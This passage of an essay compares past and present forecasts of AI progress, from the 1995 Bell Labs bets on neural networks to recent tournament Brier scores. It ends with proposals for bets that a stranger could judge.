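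The 30% rule would have been kind to a proponent. Take ImageNet in 2012 as the moment when networks won, 17 years after the dinner bets. A forecast made in 1995 for h years ahead counts as a success if

0.7h ≤ 17 ≤ 1.3h

so h can be anything from about 13.1 to 24.3. Jackel, LeCun or Hinton could have named any year from 2009 to 2019 and been right.

None of these studies counts the technologies that forecasters failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti consider perhaps the most serious limitation. This is the main issue for neural networks, because the skeptics' worst mistake was something they failed to predict, and it wouldn't appear in a list of their published forecasts.

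Forecasts about AI itself have a bad reputation, partly because of an error. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed it was a mistake.

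When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them, 54% of those from people working specifically on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. This difference would be expected if optimists choose to work on the more ambitious goal, but it doesn't show which group is right.

### How well AI researchers forecast their field now

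Recent forecasts come with probabilities, so one can score them. In 2022 a tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on the subjects in question and some superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four results in AI that then happened:

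| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both scores are much worse than they would have been if the forecasters had answered 50% every time, although this comparison is harsh because the rows cover questions with surprising outcomes. Across all 38 questions that had come due, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

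Being close to the field thus seems to have helped people forecast AI, but not by enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt with a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

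Some more recent forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had some background in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On computer security tasks they expected 62%, and the models reached 82%. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. They also gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% to three increases in the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. All three happened, for a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as if they had answered 50% each time.

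People in that survey who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy likewise had almost no connection with views about long-term risks. If the same was true in the 1990s, Hinton and LeCun's success with the long-range question is no reason to think they would have predicted dates accurately.

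In spring 2026, experts' forecasts were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. The figure was 1.5 hours on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was already 84% of what the median expert had expected by the end of December.

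Jackel erred in the other direction when he expected a theory within five years. But the proponents who believed in pre-training made the same kind of mistake that today's experts are making.

### A better bet for 1995

Welty and colleagues published only three full bets in the first three years of their column in *AI Magazine*, and needed what they call "arm twisting" to get those. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft offered ten predictions for others to bet against, but no one did. The editors attribute the shortage to bettors' even chance of being wrong in public, the lack of career credit, and the difficulty of finding a real disagreement. Each bet took several months to write, and the bettors often changed their positions while working out the terms. Jackel and Vapnik might also have changed their positions if they had been required to define "understand".

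The column's first instalment, *Place Your Bets* (2018), discouraged bets that are too general to evaluate or too specific to one person. The dinner bets had both faults, because "no one in his right mind" is general and Vapnik's side clause concerned Vapnik. Here is how the two men could have made their claims easier to judge:

| Subject | Terms in 1995 | Terms that a stranger could judge |
|---|---|---|
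| **Theory** | Conditions and bounds that explain why big networks work | By March 2000, a published theorem that puts the error of a network trained on 60,000 digits at no more than twice its measured test error |
| **Research** | No one in his right mind uses such networks | Fewer than 5% of papers at NIPS in 2004 train a multi-layer network by backpropagation |
| **Industry** | The same phrase | None of ten named companies runs such a network in March 2005 |
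| **Accuracy** | Not part of either bet | The best network makes fewer errors than the best SVM on a sealed set of digits, tested every year |

Separating research from industry matters most, because the second dinner bet mixed a question that Vapnik would probably have won with one that he lost. Welty and his colleagues settle bets by counting papers, but that method has a weakness here because NIPS reviewers were reportedly less likely to accept papers with "neural networks" in the title. The judges would have had to classify papers by the methods they used, whatever their authors called them.

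The bets also needed uneven odds, because an even bet shows at most which side of 50% someone is on. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the skeptic Gary Marcus describes a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at 10:1 odds. Whoever risks ten to win one needs to be more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of winning. Their terms include a list of tasks and a closing date, but some of the tasks, such as writing "Oscar-caliber screenplays", will still be hard to judge.

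Jackel and Vapnik could also have written down probabilities and let the difference between their Brier scores decide who paid, and how much. Someone who believes that an event has probability q, but states p, can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Each man would therefore have done best by stating what he really believed, whatever the other one said.

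*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that forecasters get feedback while it is still useful. Bell Labs had the digits, rival programs and learning curves needed for such questions in 1995. Four questions a year until 2005 would have produced 40 forecasts from each man, fewer than 84 but enough to expose serious overconfidence.
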